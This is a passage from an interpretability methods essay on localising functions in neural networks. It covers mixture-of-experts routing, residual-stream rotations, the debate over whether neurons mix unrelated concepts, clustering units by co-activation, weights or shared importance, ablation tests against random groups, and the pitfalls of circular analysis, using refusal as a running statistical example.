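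Mixture-of-experts models have another kind of built-in group. They replace one large hidden layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Each expert is easy to test as a group, but the router complicates the result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in experts look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens that reach them. In two models, the neurons looked nearly as selective when *k*-means grouped the tokens instead of the router, so much of the selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. A researcher who compares refused and answered prompts should check how often each prompt type reaches an expert before comparing activations inside it.

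Training can also give such groups a function that nobody assigned to them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split AlexNet into two branches because it did not fit on one graphics card. They reported in 2012 that the first-layer filters on one card were mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other were mostly colour-specific. This specialisation appeared in every training run, although which card held the colour filters varied.

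Cluster-level testing would work well here, because the branches are known in advance and differ in what they do. But the designers created the border between the branches by limiting the connections between them, and training only determined what each branch learned. An ordinary hidden layer has no such border, because every neuron in it can receive the same inputs and send its output to the same places.

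### How well defined is a unit?

A voxel's boundaries are arbitrary, but its signal comes from a definite piece of tissue. Whether a network unit is equally definite depends on which numbers the researcher measures.

Neurons in hidden layers are fairly well defined because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, so mixing two neurons before that step would usually change the result. Their order is arbitrary, and often so is their scale or sign. With ReLU, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect the neuron's t-value, but it does affect a plain average of several neurons' activations.

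The 131,072 Llama units in the earlier examples are less definite. They are the entries of the list that passes from block to block, which researchers call the residual stream. Its coordinates can be rotated, which replaces each number with a mixture of all of them while preserving lengths and angles. For example, multiplying the matching entries of the list (3, 4) and the weight vector (1, 0) and adding the products gives 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (4.95, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the same calculation still gives 3.

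Llama also divides the list by its overall size before each block, a step called RMSNorm, but rotation does not change that size. *QuaRot* (2024) states more generally that rotating the activations between blocks, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the model's output unchanged. The method uses such rotations to remove extreme values, which makes it easier to store the model's numbers in four bits each.

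RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if these factors differ and stay in place, the only rotations and reflections that leave the network's output unchanged are those that reorder coordinates or reverse their signs. Moving the factors into the next weight matrix allows all rotations and reflections again. LayerNorm, an older step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm.

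Rotation affects which units a test finds. Suppose sentences raise two coordinates by the same amount. A 45-degree rotation puts the whole difference into one coordinate. A t-test would then find two responding units in the original network and one in the rotated network, although both produce exactly the same text.

In practice, though, the original coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. Some behave differently from random directions, which the mathematics of the architecture does not predict. Researchers call a set of coordinates that stands out in this way a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why this happens in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, and provisionally attributed it to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the updates for each weight separately.

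A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. It trained identical models of 12 million parameters on short stories, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent with momentum. It measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. So the training algorithm can make some coordinates special even if the architecture does not. But extreme values in a few coordinates don't mean that each coordinate has its own function or that any coordinate has a neighbour.

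### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

A well-defined neuron may still be a poor unit of analysis if it responds to several unrelated things. This was the standard view for years in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

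The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so many features can coexist with little overlap. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Turner, Wu and Batson still treated this as normal in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Researchers often respond by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as combinations of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

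In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this view rests on misread evidence. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the original InceptionV1 studies. The essay blames that network's confusing late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. In a version with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is active in both directions has two.)

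These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one function. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one function that expanded, but another researcher might count two.

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The two seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions. A contrast based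 on activations could still lead researchers to mistake the "John" neuron for a hacking unit or a religion unit, depending on the prompts.

Other work supports treating neurons as units, but doesn't show that every neuron has a single meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model to zero, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some had several.

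inneratom-ai repeated the zeroing experiment on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list the neurons behind a single prediction. It is weaker evidence against Cammarata's main claim, because a large model could use many neurons that each have a clear meaning.

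Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden neurons, partly because the residual stream has much more need for compression. If this is right, researchers who want to localise a function should measure hidden neurons instead of block outputs. Block outputs have the further disadvantage that their coordinates can be rotated.

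The new findings strengthen the case for testing single neurons, but they don't justify grouping neurons by their number in the layer. Even if every neuron had exactly one clear meaning, the neurons would still be in a random order.

### A behaviour spread over a thousand units

The hardest case for any method of localisation is a behaviour that depends on a direction involving many units, each of which changes very little. Suppose that refusal involves 1,000 of the 4,096 units in one block's output. A researcher could read it from the weighted sum

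$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{1000} v_j a_j, \qquad v_j = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}$$

Half the weights are positive and half are negative. Each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of $s$ differs by 3 between refused and answered prompts. The sum separates the two kinds of prompt well, but each unit's average differs by only $3/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.095$.

With 240 prompts of each kind, the expected Z-score is about 33 for the sum and 1.04 for a single unit (or −1.04 if its weight is negative). A Bonferroni correction for 4,096 units requires a Z-score above 4, and on average fewer than one of the direction's thousand units would pass. Taking the top 1% by t-value, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, would select about 28 units that belong to the direction and 13 that don't, and would miss the other 97% of the direction's units.

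Grouping doesn't solve the problem by itself. Even with the right thousand units, the positive and negative responses would cancel in a plain average. By the rule in the previous section, the leading factor would follow refusal only if the noise correlation between units were below about 0.002.

Estimating the direction from labelled prompts works much better. The researcher subtracts the average activations for answered prompts from those for refused prompts, and uses the 4,096 differences as weights. With 240 prompts of each kind, most of the weights are largely noise, but the weighted sum of activations should separate new refused prompts from new answered ones by about 1.4 standard deviations. With 2,400 of each, the separation rises to about 2.6. The method detects refusal reliably but does not identify a small set of units responsible for it.

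For block outputs, the number of units involved depends on the choice of axes. A rotation could turn the direction into a single coordinate, on which refused and answered prompts would differ by 3 standard deviations, without changing the model's behaviour. Hidden neurons don't allow such rotations, so a spread over a thousand of them would be a property of the network. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these generally represent concepts related to the fact. Such neurons might form a useful group if a researcher could identify them by what they do.

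Single neurons can still be informative. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A direction is not necessarily a functional part either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these effects, so they may be unusual, and the result does not rule out directions with one consistent meaning. But a direction that separates refused from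 answered prompts may have other effects at other strengths.

A researcher can still locate the direction by depth and by position in the text, since both axes have a real order. One way is to estimate the direction separately at each of Llama's 32 blocks, using half the prompts, and test the resulting sums on the other half. With only 32 tests, a Bonferroni correction requires a Z-score of about 3. If the sums first separate the prompts at block 14, and only from the last token of the request onwards, the researcher has found where the difference becomes readable, both in depth and in the text, without having to decide which of the 4,096 units it belongs to.

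## Grouping units by shared activity or by weights

In the brain, nearby voxels tend to behave alike. Researchers who study neural networks can instead measure directly which units behave alike and cluster them. They can use the same algorithms that divide the brain into patches, without requiring that grouped units be neighbours.

### Three ways to measure closeness

The most common measure is co-activation. The researcher runs the network on a few thousand prompts, records every unit's activation and correlates each pair of units. A unit's sign is often arbitrary, so the link between two units is usually measured by the absolute or squared value of their correlation. Llama's 131,072 block outputs form about 8.6 billion pairs, so many studies use fewer units or keep only the strongest links.

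Grouping units by their connection weights requires no prompts. The absolute value of the weight between two units is the strength of their link. Weights run from one layer to the next, so two units in the same layer have no direct link and end up in the same cluster only if they connect to the same units in other layers.

To group units by shared importance, the researcher lists the units that most influence the network's prediction on each prompt, then links units that often appear on the same lists. The resulting groups can differ from those based on co-activation. For example, two units may both become active on long prompts although only one of them affects the prediction. Their activations would be highly correlated, but they would never appear on the same list.

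All three measures produce a table of link strengths, which the normalised cut can divide. Many network studies use community detection instead, which doesn't need the number of groups in advance. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) looks for the grouping with the highest modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j,k\ \text{in the same group}}\left(A_{jk} - \frac{d_j d_k}{2m}\right)$$

Here $A_{jk}$ is the strength of the link between units $j$ and $k$, $d_j$ is the total strength of unit $j$'s links, and $m$ is the total for the whole graph. The subtracted term is the strength we would expect if the links were placed at random. A grouping scores well if units in the same group have stronger links to each other than this expected strength. As *Clustering units in neural networks* points out, a module in this sense is only a tightly linked group, whereas an engineer would expect a module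 to have its own function.

Smoothness serves three purposes in fMRI, and these measures serve only some of them. Grouping units by co-activation makes averaging worthwhile again because the units in a cluster share a signal, although they probably share noise too. Grouping by weights doesn't guarantee a shared signal, since a strong weight can connect a unit to one that it suppresses. Grouping by shared importance brings together units that influence the same predictions, but some may do so when their activation rises and others when it falls. All three measures keep the choice of groups manageable, but none gives a group a location that a researcher could look up in another network. The researcher can find the same group there only by what it responds to or what it does.

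### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied the normalised cut to the weights of image-recognition networks. To test whether trained networks divide into clusters at all, they compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer.

Suppose we pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, then pick one of the links attached to its units, with stronger links more likely to be picked. The cut value divided by $k$ is the probability that the link leads out of the cluster. Filan and colleagues calculated cut values for ten clusters in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had trained these networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and then removed 90% of the weights. The probability was 67% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled copies, compared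 with about 90% if the units were divided at random into ten equal clusters. All ten networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies, so the clusters were not due to chance, but most of the link strength was still between clusters rather than within them.

Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks trained on a smaller image collection usually were not, unless training included both dropout and the removal of weights. When Filan and colleagues divided the digit networks into two clusters instead of ten, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

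Filan and colleagues also tried to encourage clusters by choosing a task with separable parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. This suggests that weight clusters can reflect a division of labour, but the study did not test what any individual cluster did.

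Another weakness of weight clusters is that they can differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. But it makes the unit's links to the previous layer four times as strong relative to its links to the next one, which could move the unit to a different cluster. Correlations between activations aren't affected by this rescaling.

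### Testing the clusters against random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters themselves, so their study is the closest to cluster-level testing in fMRI. They grouped the units of image networks by weights and, separately, by the squared rank correlation of the units' activations. They used 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for large ones, then split each cluster by layer. In convolutional networks, they treated each feature map as one unit.

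They then ablated each group and measured how much the network's accuracy fell on images they had not used for clustering. Ablating almost any group can lower accuracy somewhat, and ablating a larger group tends to lower it more. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If ablating a group lowers accuracy more than ablating almost any of the random groups, neither its size nor its layer can explain the difference.

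To combine the results for a network's $n$ groups, they calculated

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is group $i$'s rank among its random counterparts, scaled so that values near 0 mean unusually great damage. If the groups were no different from random ones, $F$ would be about 0.98. It was higher than this in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method that they tested by ablation. However, the average effect went in the expected direction in only seven of the 20. In VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet, ablating a typical weight cluster did about 1.5 times as much damage as ablating a random group. In a smaller network of the same family, it did only about half as much.

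These results are compatible because $F$ gives most weight to the groups that do the most damage. Clustering found some unusually important groups and many that mattered less than random ones. Weight clusters and activation clusters did about equally well, even though clustering by weights used no information about how the network responds to images.

Hod and colleagues also checked whether each group had a coherent function. If a group specialised in dogs, for instance, ablating it should hurt accuracy on dogs more than on other classes. The groups almost never passed this test, and were often less specific to a class than random groups were. Results were better in another test, in which the researchers generated an image to activate a whole group as strongly as possible. In one network, this worked about twice as well for activation clusters as for random groups, partly because activation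 clusters are built from correlated units, which are easier to activate together. Weight clusters don't have this advantage, and their improvement over random groups was at most about 22%.

The method works better for whole networks than for single clusters. With 19 random groups, even a cluster that scores better than all of them has a p-value of 0.05, which would not be significant after correction for many clusters. Testing 1,000 clusters individually with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 19,999 random groups for each cluster. Hod and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate across networks and methods.

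### Groups that are active together

Some researchers have borrowed the grouping step directly from fMRI. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a common way to find brain regions that are active together when no task schedule is available. It treats each unit's activation as a mixture of a few hidden series:

$$x_j(t) = \sum_k A_{jk}\, s_k(t)$$

The algorithm chooses the series $s_k$ to be as statistically independent of each other as possible. The units with the largest values of $A_{jk}$ form group $k$, and a unit can belong to several groups.

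In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to three language models, treating each token as a time point. They found ten template groups from 100 texts, then analysed another 100 texts one at a time to see whether the groups reappeared. They counted two groups as a match if the units they shared made up more than 20% of the distinct units across both, so two groups of 30 units need to share only about ten. Across four kinds of text, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few. The recurring groups could also be a peculiarity of GPT-2, the smallest model.

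They also ablated the groups in GPT-2, which has 9,216 units of the kind they measured. Without ablation, the model classified 86% of news articles correctly. Ablating one group of 36 units reduced this to 57%, but ablating another group of 72 units reduced it only to 85%. Six of the ten groups each reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points when ablated. Ablating all ten groups, less than 2% of the units, reduced accuracy to 56%, whereas ablating a random 15% of units left it at 85%.

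The random set was much larger, so the number of units cannot explain the difference. But the ICA groups may have contained the units with the largest outputs, and ablating those might do great damage however the researcher found them. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of a few individually important neurons, uses stricter controls, including random neurons from the same layer and type of component, and neurons with unusually large weights. Such controls would show whether the ICA groups differ from other units in anything besides their location and the size of their weights.

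The damage was not specific to a task either when Liu and colleagues ablated ten groups in Qwen. The model's score fell to zero on five of seven tasks because it no longer produced sensible answers. The units were clearly essential, but the result does not link them to any one function. They were also coordinates of the layers' outputs, so rotating those coordinates would leave the hidden series unchanged but could produce different lists of units.

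Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, similarly summarised each model's units by finding 64 typical activation patterns over the course of a spoken story and assigning every unit to the pattern it followed most closely. In the Llama models, combinations of the 64 patterns explained about half the variation in the activity of 131,072 units. They then used the patterns to predict fMRI scans of 59 people who had heard the same story, and tested which voxels each pattern predicted, with FDR correction. The results therefore show which brain areas have activity similar to the patterns, but not whether the model depends on any of the groups of units.

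Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used co-activation to propose groups of attention heads and ablation to test them. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded whether each head focused on a single token more strongly than usual. A regression then predicted each head's state from those of all the others, so two heads were strongly linked only if the remaining heads could not account for their co-activation. Xu clustered the heads by these links, ablated one cluster and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

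The clearest result came from OLMo 1B, a small language model, on ordinary text. Ablating a group of ten heads reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 28% to 10%, while ablating random sets of heads slightly reduced its average prediction error. The ten heads were all in the first two layers, and Xu's general procedure draws the random heads from the whole model, so depth may explain some of the difference. Another test took its random heads from the same layer as the group and found a smaller gap, but the model got only 1% of the answers right before ablation, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

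Xu's results on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, show why co-activation is not enough to identify a functional unit. At first, Xu found no useful clusters on ordinary text. Xu then sorted the inputs by which experts they used, and one set produced clusters whose agreement with known types of head was about three standard deviations above the average for random sortings. But when Xu ablated the most promising group of 22 co-active heads, the model's predictions on these texts improved, and they improved more on the inputs where the clusters had not appeared.

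Xu used existing labels for the heads to choose the number of clusters and the group to test, and ran the clustering and the ablations on the same inputs. The four groups from ordinary models passed the test with this help, so a fully automatic search might do worse.

### Groups that affect the output together

Grouping by shared importance avoids some of these failures, because a unit has to affect the output before it can join a group. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) did this with whole weight matrices (such as the one an attention layer uses to compare tokens) instead of single units. For each of 174 multiple-choice datasets, they removed the less useful weights and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They also had ChatGPT label the skills each question required, then grouped matrices that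 mattered for the same skills.

The groups had different mixtures of skills, but the skills did not fall into the categories psychologists use, such as memory and language. To test the groups, Bhandari and colleagues trained the models further, changing only one group of components. This changed the weights more than training a random set of the same size, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the components worked best. The test would miss a group that matters for a skill but is no easier to improve than the rest of the model, so it is weaker evidence about localisation than ablation would be.

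Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, also describe their method in terms of clusters, but a cluster there is just the list of neurons that score above a threshold for one question. The score estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. The method then favours neurons that appear on few other lists:

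$$\text{final score} = \text{contribution} \times \ln\frac{\text{number of lists}}{\text{lists containing the neuron} + 1}$$

It also removes neurons that matter for a wide range of questions. Many of these neurons promote punctuation, common words or the answer letters. About 13 neurons remain for each school-subject question. When Chen and colleagues set these neurons to zero in Llama-2-7B, the probability of the correct answer changed 5.6 times as much for the question used to identify them as for unrelated questions. The ratio was 0.55 for an equal number of random neurons, and 1.1 without the two steps that penalise widely shared neurons. These results support careful selection of individual neurons but don't involve grouping.

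The same study maps the model by layer and neuron number, and reports visible regions for different subjects. Only the depth of these regions is informative, because the neuron numbering is arbitrary.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence for groups so far. They searched for groups of hidden neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing any behaviours in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every neuron affected the model's most likely next token $\hat y$:

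$$\text{importance}_j = \left|\, h_j \,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

Each neuron's score is its activation $h_j$ multiplied by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation, which approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The study kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers and counted how often each pair appeared together.

Neurons that are often important will share many prompts by chance, so Shilov and colleagues used a Z-score that accounts for how often each neuron is important. If two neurons are each important for 1% of ten million prompts, we would expect them to share about 1,000 prompts by chance. To reach the minimum Z-score of 8, they would need to share roughly 1,250. The researchers then used a community-detection algorithm to look for groups whose average link strength exceeded a chosen level. They repeated this at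 six levels because no single level suited every behaviour.

They tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group passed if ablating it substantially changed the prediction and ablating nearly all the other hidden neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating the six changed most predictions after "an", whereas ablating six random neurons changed almost none. Keeping only the six, plus four generally important neurons, out of the 86,016 in their layers largely preserved the predictions.

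Groups of up to 128 neurons passed for 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. A pass can involve a single layer, so it explains only part of how the model reached its prediction. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that passed across at least 12 layers. Most groups handled common phrases, particular words, grammar or formatting, although some copied names or did arithmetic. The method considers only the prompt's last token and assigns each neuron to only one group per level, so it may miss mechanisms that span several tokens or share neurons.

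The "an" group also shows an advantage of testing neurons together. Shilov and colleagues first ablated nearly all the other hidden neurons in the six layers, then removed members of the group and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no change. With all six neurons in the group present, the distance was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. In the group that copies names, however, removing a single neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37.

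### Comparison with individually selected units

None of these comparisons is between a group and the same number of individually selected units, so it remains unclear how much the grouping step contributes. Even in the "an" example, the search began by ranking single neurons, and one of the six could produce most of the effect alone, reducing the distance from 4.56 to 0.68.

Selecting units individually can work well without grouping them. Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, carried out a standard fMRI analysis of Galactica-125M, a small language model trained on scientific text. They alternated prompts about one field, such as palaeontology, with prompts about other topics, then fitted a linear model to each of 259,744 outputs inside the network and applied a Bonferroni correction. For each field, they listed the outputs that responded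 in at least three of four runs. In a fifth run with new prompts, they correctly identified all five fields by measuring how much the responding outputs overlapped with each list.

The test treats successive tokens as independent, which they are not, so its p-values are probably too small, but the success on new prompts does not depend on them. That success shows that many single units respond to a topic reliably enough to identify it, but not that they are necessary for the model to write about it.

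*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an ablation test of the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with the largest estimated contribution to each type of task. Ablating the neurons selected for language tasks reduced accuracy on those tasks by about 20 percentage points. For every type of task, ablating its own neurons did more damage than ablating those selected for other types. This held whether the researchers set the neurons to zero, to their average values, or to their values on a different input.

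These neurons form a functional group in that they matter for the same tasks, but the researchers used those tasks to find them. Clustering would improve on individual scores if it found groups they miss, or found the same groups with fewer labelled examples. A direct test would be to choose 300 units by each method, using the same labelled prompts, and compare how much ablating each set harms performance on new prompts.

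### Maps drawn from similarity

Researchers who have measured how similar units are can also arrange them on a page so that similar units lie side by side. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) does this for hidden layers and colours the layout by how strongly the units respond to different groups of inputs. The pictures look like brain scans and make it easy to compare a network's responses to, for instance, two digits. As the paper acknowledges, they do not explain the network by themselves. Someone still has to find out what each region does.

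A map that places similar units close together adds no evidence beyond the similarities used to make it. If ten co-active units form a patch, the patch shows only that they are co-active. The map can also distort the similarities. On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other, so a map of four equally similar units has to place some pairs closer together than others. A researcher could mistake this distortion for a border between groups. Clustering the original similarities avoids this problem.

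The shuffling test from the previous section is also too easy for such a map to pass if it reuses the prompts used to build the map. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 unrelated units in a layer on 50 prompts. By chance, each unit will have a partner with a correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative. A layout that puts these partners together will easily beat a shuffled one on those prompts, but the advantage will disappear on new prompts.

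A map provides new evidence if its positions come from a different source than the groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text, then tests whether the members of a group also have similar directions in the model's activation space. A feature's direction gives it a position that is not calculated from how often features occur together. The null hypothesis is that the members of a group are spread evenly through the space.

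The study tries several measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient matches the geometry best. Phi is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The choice of measure matters because most features are inactive most of the time. If two features are each active in 100 of 10,000 texts and never together, they still agree on 98% of the texts because both are usually inactive. Their phi is about −0.01. If they share 50 texts, agreement rises only to 99%, but phi rises to about 0.5.

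The groups do occupy different regions, which the study calls lobes by analogy with the brain. A lobe for code and mathematics appears with every measure. This is better evidence of spatial organisation than a layout drawn from co-activation, but feature directions and co-activation are not fully independent. A sparse autoencoder activates a feature when the model's activations point in roughly that feature's direction, so features with similar directions will tend to respond to similar text anyway. The lobes are also regions of activation space rather than sets of neurons. A feature's direction can involve thousands of the model's units, and two lobes can involve the same units.

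## Valid tests: independent grouping and the right null

Whether a test of a group of units is valid depends on how the researcher chose the group. If the researcher uses the same prompts to choose the units and to test them, the group can look highly significant even though none of its units responds.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose that none of the 10,000 units in a layer has anything to do with refusal. A researcher compares refused prompts with answered ones, calculates a Z-score for every unit and keeps the 1% with the highest scores. Without any signal, the scores follow the standard normal distribution, and the top 1% of that distribution averages about 2.67. If the noise is independent between units, the average activation of the 100 chosen units scores

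$$Z = 2.67 \times \sqrt{100} \approx 27$$

On new prompts, the same group would score about 0, give or take 1. Shared noise makes the false result smaller but doesn't remove it. With a noise correlation of 0.1 between every pair of units, the group would still score about 7.7 on the original prompts.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this circular analysis, or double dipping. They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57, while another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the bias may have been small or may not have affected the main claim.

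They also showed that an analysis can split its data and still be circular. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgement tasks. The researchers first used all the scans to select every voxel in one visual region that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then split the scans into halves, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. It identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified the type of object about 75% of the time but could no longer identify the task.

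Correcting for multiple tests when searching for a region doesn't make it safe to test that region on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C or D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for the whole image, then compared A with B inside it. The second test was falsely significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, because some voxels at the edge were selected partly due to noise that raised their response to A. A researcher would make the same mistake by using sentences and non-words to find a group of units in Llama, then using the same sentences to test whether the group responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of real words.

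Even a comparison that seems unrelated to the test can be an unsafe way to choose units. Suppose a researcher has 20 refused prompts and 1,000 answered ones, and wants units that are active in both conditions. The researcher adds each unit's average activations in the two conditions and keeps the units with the highest sums. The average over 20 prompts is much noisier than the average over 1,000, so a high sum mostly reflects a refused average that is high by chance. If the 10,000 units are identical apart from noise, the sum and the difference have a correlation of 0.96, and the top 1% by sum would score about 26 on the difference. Choosing units by their average over all 1,020 prompts avoids this problem because it gives the noisier condition a proportionally smaller weight. The simple sum is also safe if both conditions have the same number of prompts.

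*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who sort recorded neurons into low and high groups by their activity before a treatment, then find that activity rises in the low group and falls in the high group afterwards. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron with an unusually low first measurement will probably have a more typical second one.

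### Groups chosen with the labels

If the labels influenced a group in any way, the researcher needs new prompts to test it. This applies to a group chosen by ranking, such as the top 1% of units by t-value. It also applies if the researcher used the labels to reverse the signs of some units, choose the number of clusters or decide which layer to report.

This is easy in networks, because the same units are present for every prompt. A researcher can choose a group on half the prompts and test that group on the other half. But the two halves should not share much noise. For fMRI, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest choosing voxels on the odd-numbered scanning runs and testing them on the even-numbered ones, because noise carries over from one image to the next within a run. Similarly, for a language model, all the prompts from one template or topic should go in the same half. If refused prompts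 about chemistry appear in both halves, a unit that responds to chemistry words will be selected in one half and pass the test in the other.

Testing on half the prompts lowers a unit's expected Z-score by about 30%. Cross-validation recovers much of this loss by repeating the split several times and testing on a different part each time. The researcher has to choose the group again for every split, so the result is evidence for the selection method more than for any single list of units. Comparing the lists also shows how consistent the method is. Two random lists of 100 units from a layer of 10,000 would share one unit on average, so if the lists from separate sets of prompts share 70, the method is finding much the same group each time.

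### Groups formed without the labels

Clustering by co-activation doesn't use the prompt labels, so a researcher can test the resulting groups on the same prompts by shuffling the labels. This works like the permutation test for fMRI, with prompts in place of people, except that the groups stay the same in every shuffle and the threshold comes from the highest group score instead of the size of the largest patch.

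If no unit in the network is related to the behaviour, the labels are interchangeable, so this test is exact however the algorithm formed the groups. The shuffling must match how the researcher collected the prompts. If every refused prompt has a matched answered one, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. If all the prompts from a template have the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole templates.

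When some units do respond to the behaviour, the test is only approximate for the other groups, because the responding units bring the labels into the clustering. Take two units with independent noise, each of which has an average $d$ standard deviations higher for refused prompts than for answered ones. Over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

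This gives 0.06 for a $d$ of 0.5, 0.2 for a $d$ of 1, and 0.5 for a $d$ of 2. The units share only the contrast, but a clustering algorithm will tend to group them together.

That helps with detection, since it concentrates the responding units in a few groups. But the researcher can't then cite such a group as evidence that refusal units belong together in the network, because the choice of prompts helped create it. If half the prompts had been in French and half in English, the same algorithm might have grouped the units by language.

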